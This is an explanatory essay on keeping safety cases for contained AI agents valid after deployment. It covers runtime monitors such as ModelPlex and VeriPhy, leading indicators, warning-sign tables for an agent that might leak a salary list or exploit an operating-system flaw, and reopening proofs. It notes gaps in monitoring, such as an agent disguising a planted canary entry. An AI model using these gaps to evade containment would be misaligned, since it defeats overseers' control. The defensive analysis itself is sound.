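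They no longer recommend adding up doubts as a general method, because the result gets worse as an argument grows and largely ignores how its parts support each other. The sum is still a valid bound for a list of assumptions that must all be true. Their new method treats different kinds of argument differently, but it can also give odd results. In one example, tests give 95% confidence in a claim about a program, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The method then multiplies this by the assessor's 90% confidence that the two are independent enough, which gives 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from the tests alone, although extra evidence for a claim should not make it less credible.

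### Recording residual doubts in words

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argues that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case, and that assessors should look separately at the support for the case, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain. They should accept a remaining doubt only as a conscious decision, and record it. They finish by writing a "sentencing statement", which describes their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision about deployment.

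Bloomfield and Rushby's later report sorts residual doubts by the risk they pose:

- **Significant:** a single doubt exceeds the acceptable risk, so the developers have to resolve it.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is acceptable, but many together may not be. For example, 10 unresolved warnings from an automatic code checker might be acceptable when 100 would not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts whose combined risk is acceptable.
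- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind together pose an acceptable risk.

For the file-reading agent, the possibility of a flaw in Linux is a significant doubt while the salary list is on the same computer. It may become a minor doubt if the company moves the list to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

Both verbal and numerical risk estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' serious concerns about the rocket's seals. Even calling a doubt "minor" requires some idea of how likely and how harmful the problem would be.

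A reasonable compromise is to record each doubt in words, with a range for the risk and the reasons for it. The company might put the chance of a false assumption between 0.5% and 5%, and the chance of a leak in that case between 10% and 100%. The risk is then between 0.05% and 5%. If the company would accept a 5% risk, it can go ahead. If it would accept no more than 0.01%, it should keep the agent away from the list. If its limit is 1%, the risk could be above or below that limit, so the company needs better evidence or a safer design.

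## Monitoring assumptions after deployment

An assumption that was true during an audit can become false afterward, for example if somebody starts a second gate. Rechecking the proof files won't reveal the change because the files stay the same, so somebody has to monitor the deployed system.

A program can check some assumptions while the system runs. It can test whether an input is within the permitted range, whether a destination is on the approved list, and which versions of the compiler and the AI model are in use. For other assumptions, people have to rely on indirect signs. A program can look for leaks only through channels that somebody has thought of, so it can't confirm that no other channels exist. It also can't confirm that operators are honest.

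### ModelPlex: a runtime check derived from a proof

Monitoring only the safety property would raise the alarm after the agent had already overspent. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a monitor for software that controls something physical, such as a car. The monitor checks whether the system still behaves as the model does, so it can detect a departure while the system is still safe.

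The method starts from a proof that the model is safe. The model contains the choices the controller may make and equations for the physical response. A theorem prover derives the check before deployment, and the monitor then uses it:

1. The prover starts with the statement "the model can get from state x to state x⁺ ", where x and x⁺ stand for two successive sets of measurements.
2. It simplifies this statement by replacing the model's endless loop with a single control cycle and the differential equations with their solutions.
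3. Some of the remaining conditions are always true, and the prover removes them. The others depend on the measurements. Together they form the check, which is now ordinary arithmetic.
4. While the system runs, the monitor puts each new pair of measurements into the check. If the check fails, the monitor switches to a fallback action that is safe according to the model.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of measurements passes, the system is safe at every measurement. Each pair that passes is a step the model could have taken. Together, these steps form a run of the model, and the original proof covers every run.

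### A braking example

Suppose an AI drives a car towards a wall. The model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 4 m/s² and that the monitor runs at least every 0.1 seconds. At speed v, the car travels up to 0.1v metres before the next check and then needs up to v²/8 metres to stop. Under the model, the car may hold its speed only if the wall is at least 0.1v + v²/8 metres away. At 20 metres per second, this is 2 + 50 = 52 metres.

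ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- **The controller monitor** checks each command before it takes effect. If the AI chooses to hold 20 m/s at 60 metres from the wall, the command passes. At 51 metres it fails, and the car brakes instead. Nobody has to verify the AI.
- **The model monitor** compares measurements. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be 19.6 m/s or less. A reading of 19.9 means that the brakes are achieving only 1 m/s², perhaps because of ice.
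- **The prediction monitor** tests each command against a model that allows for a limited error. If a slope could make the car up to 1 m/s faster than intended, it might travel 2.1 metres before the next check and then need 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop. The car may then hold its speed only if it is at least 57.2 metres from the wall.

Suppose the car starts braking 50 metres from the wall and the road is icy. The model monitor detects the false assumption after 0.1 seconds, with 48 metres left. But the car slows at only 1 m/s², so it needs another 198 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 17 m/s. The fallback didn't prevent the crash because it was to brake, which depended on the same false assumption.

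Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after a system departs from its model only if the departure has a known limit. They simulated a water tank whose controller ran every two seconds. When an unexpected extra inflow began during one cycle, the model monitor detected it at the end of that cycle. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing because the extra inflow was small. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed the problem, since the commands were permissible.

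### What the monitor and the fallback assume

In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues turned such monitors into verified machine code and tested them on a small robot. The robot's top speed was 25 cm per second and checks were up to 0.22 seconds apart, so it could travel up to 5.5 cm between them. The monitor let it drive only if any obstacle was at least that far away. When the researchers used a faulty controller that sped up near an obstacle, the fallback stopped the robot about 2.6 cm short.

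This result still depends on several assumptions:

- **The sensors are accurate.** The robot's distance readings could be wrong by up to 3 cm. If an obstacle is 5 cm away but the reading is 8 cm, the robot may drive 5.5 cm and hit it. A larger margin solves this problem, but not the fact that the sensor detected only about 94% of obstacles.
- **There is enough time to react.** If a check comes late, the robot travels further than the model allows. Bohrer and colleagues made the program tidy its memory after every cycle to keep the timing predictable.
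- **The untrusted controller cannot alter the monitor's memory.** This is similar to effect exclusivity, and VeriPhy does not prove it.
- **The fallback is still safe.** Bohrer and colleagues do not guarantee this once the physical assumptions have failed.

A later paper, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), extends ModelPlex to systems that the monitor can observe only partly.

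The spending gate could use a similar check. Before each payment, it would compare its counter, c, with the amount that has left the bank account that day, and block the payment if they differ. Suppose the first gate has paid out $40 when somebody starts a second one. The second gate's counter is 0, but $40 has left the account, so it blocks every payment. Blocking payments is a better fallback than braking on ice because it works however many gates there are.

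The new check has its own assumptions, though. The bank has to report payments immediately, and nothing else may use the account. If two gates start the day at 0 and run the check at the same moment, each can still pay out $100.

### Leading indicators for what no program can observe

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes monitoring the remaining assumptions with leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or is weakening. Companies have mostly looked for signs that suit a whole industry, such as a maintenance backlog, and Leveson thinks this has achieved little. She recommends deriving the signs from the assumptions of the specific system instead. Collecting more data does not replace this step. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 measurements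 a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such signs might look like. A cockpit device tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. Safety depended on pilots obeying the device when an air traffic controller told them something different, on airlines training them to do so, and on two controllers being on duty. The Swiss control centre had been breaking the two-controller rule at night for some time, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. Both failures were easy to check for, but apparently nobody was making sure that the training took place.

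Leveson would choose which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. She distrusts such estimates. A battery problem on the Boeing 787 was assumed to occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Her test suits AI containment, where most probabilities are guesses. But it doesn't help much with setting priorities, because almost any assumption about a capable agent could plausibly fail. She suggests ranking the indicators by how severe the harm would be.

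Each indicator needs an assumption, a way to check it, a time to check it and an action to take. For the agent that reads files in /work, some indicators might be:

| Assumption | Warning sign | When to check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no unknown route to the salary list | An invented entry, planted in the list, appears in the agent's output | Every output | Stop the agent and find the route |
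| Overseers read requests before approving them | Most approvals take less than five seconds | Weekly | Review recent approvals and give each overseer fewer requests |
| The agent cannot exploit a flaw in the operating system | The sandbox blocks many more unusual system calls than before | Daily | Stop the agent and repeat the attack trials |
| Staff ask for a review before they add a tool | An installed tool is missing from the approved list | Hourly | Remove the tool and find out who added it |

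The absence of a warning sign is only weak evidence, because an agent could leak the salary list without the planted entry or disguise the entry.

People can also defeat an indicator by changing its threshold. Before the 1984 gas leak at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the refrigeration was switched off, probably to save money, and the alarm temperature was raised to match. Leveson recommends writing the response plan before an assumption fails, when people have less reason to deny the problem. She adds that people outside the project may have to do the monitoring, because they are under less pressure to keep it running.

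Evidence that the method works is limited. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, a related method identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and the managers adopted 14. The trial did not measure whether the adopted signs prevented accidents.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, ties measurements to particular claims in the safety case. Each measurement, called a safety performance indicator, has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has been harmed.

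Suppose a safety case includes the claim that an AI monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. The operator could test the monitor with 3,000 invented harmful requests a month. If the true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the monitor will miss three a month on average, and eight or more in only about 1% of months. Eight misses in a month would be a reasonable threshold for reopening the claim.

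A monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 in a month, so a month without misses does not prove that its error rate is lower. To test a claim of 1 in 100,000 equally well, the operator would need 300,000 requests. For very rare failures, monitoring the assumptions behind the claim is more practical.

### Safety cases that update with the system

If developers release a new version every week, people cannot rewrite the whole safety case each time. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework (CAF), which stores the case as linked, machine-readable records. Each record contains a claim about one component, a measured value, the measurement method, the evidence, and the conditions under which the claim applies. For example, a record might contain the claim that an image classifier scored 0.85 on a robustness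 test with a particular dataset and software version.

The record also includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the component's contents. If a developer changes the component, the hash no longer matches. The software then follows the links and rechecks only the claims that depend on that component.

Zhao illustrates CAF with a chatbot that answers questions from a store of documents. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80 to 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95. CAF calculates a new accuracy of (8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92 without testing the merged collection. After deployment, the rate of factual errors in live answers rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so both happen.

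The example shows how the parts fit together, but Zhao calls it a proof of concept and does not measure whether CAF makes systems safer. It also contains assumptions that CAF does not check. The figure of 0.92 describes the documents, not the answers. If 60% of questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86.

Automatically returning to the previous version may not reduce the errors either. Zhao attributes their rise to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, and the previous version would face the same questions. Hashes are similarly limited because they reveal changes to a file, but not changes in what users ask or what a bank charges.

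### Changes that should reopen a proof

Leveson calls a foreseeable change that requires a planned response a signpost. For a containment proof, the signposts should include at least these:

| Change | Effect on the safety argument | What to do before relying on it again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | Effect exclusivity or the policy may fail | Work out everything the tool can affect, then model or restrict it |
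| The operator switches to a new AI model | A theorem about arbitrary actions still holds, but evidence about the old model's abilities or behaviour no longer applies | Repeat the attack trials and behavioural tests |
| The developers update the compiler | A proof about the old binary does not cover the new one, and a proof about source code now relies on a different compiler | Rebuild, then rerun the binary proof or the conformance tests |
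| The operator changes a limit, folder or permission | The theorem may still hold but permit something harmful | Review everything that the new settings allow and the old ones did not |
| The operator moves the system to a new processor or operating system | The model of the surroundings may be wrong | Repeat the conformance and isolation tests |
| Somebody finds a soundness bug in the proof checker | The checker may have accepted an invalid proof | Recheck the proof with a repaired version |
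| An incident or near miss happens, here or at another user of the same software | An assumption or the specification may be wrong | Find the cause and reopen every claim that relied on it |

Software can enforce several of these assumptions. The launch program could block the agent from starting if the binary, the tool list or the policy differs from the version in the safety case. Enforcement is harder when the AI model runs on a provider's computers, because the provider might update the model without changing the model's name. The operator needs a fixed version or a contract that requires notice of updates.

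When a check fails, the operator should also examine everything the agent did since the last successful check, because the guarantee may not have held during that time. If the last successful check was at 6 p.m. on Monday and the next one failed at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the operator should review the whole day. If an incident happens while every listed assumption still appears to be true, either a check is faulty or the list is incomplete.

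### What the rules require as of December 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a list of assumptions. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. In the report, they must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

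The code also requires developers to update the report if one of the stated conditions arises or if they have other good reasons to think the justification has been seriously weakened. Its examples include new tools, further training and serious incidents. If developers plan the change, they must update the report before the release. Signing the code is voluntary, and it does not require developers to report every assumption behind a formal proof.

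Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the act's provisions on developers' safety frameworks also take effect on 1 January 2028. A framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations, the risks of using models internally, and how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

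That list does not mention assumptions. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. A developer could include an assumption register among these protocols, and an auditor could then check whether the developer keeps it up to date. But an auditor who checks only compliance with the act may have no grounds to object if the developer has no register.
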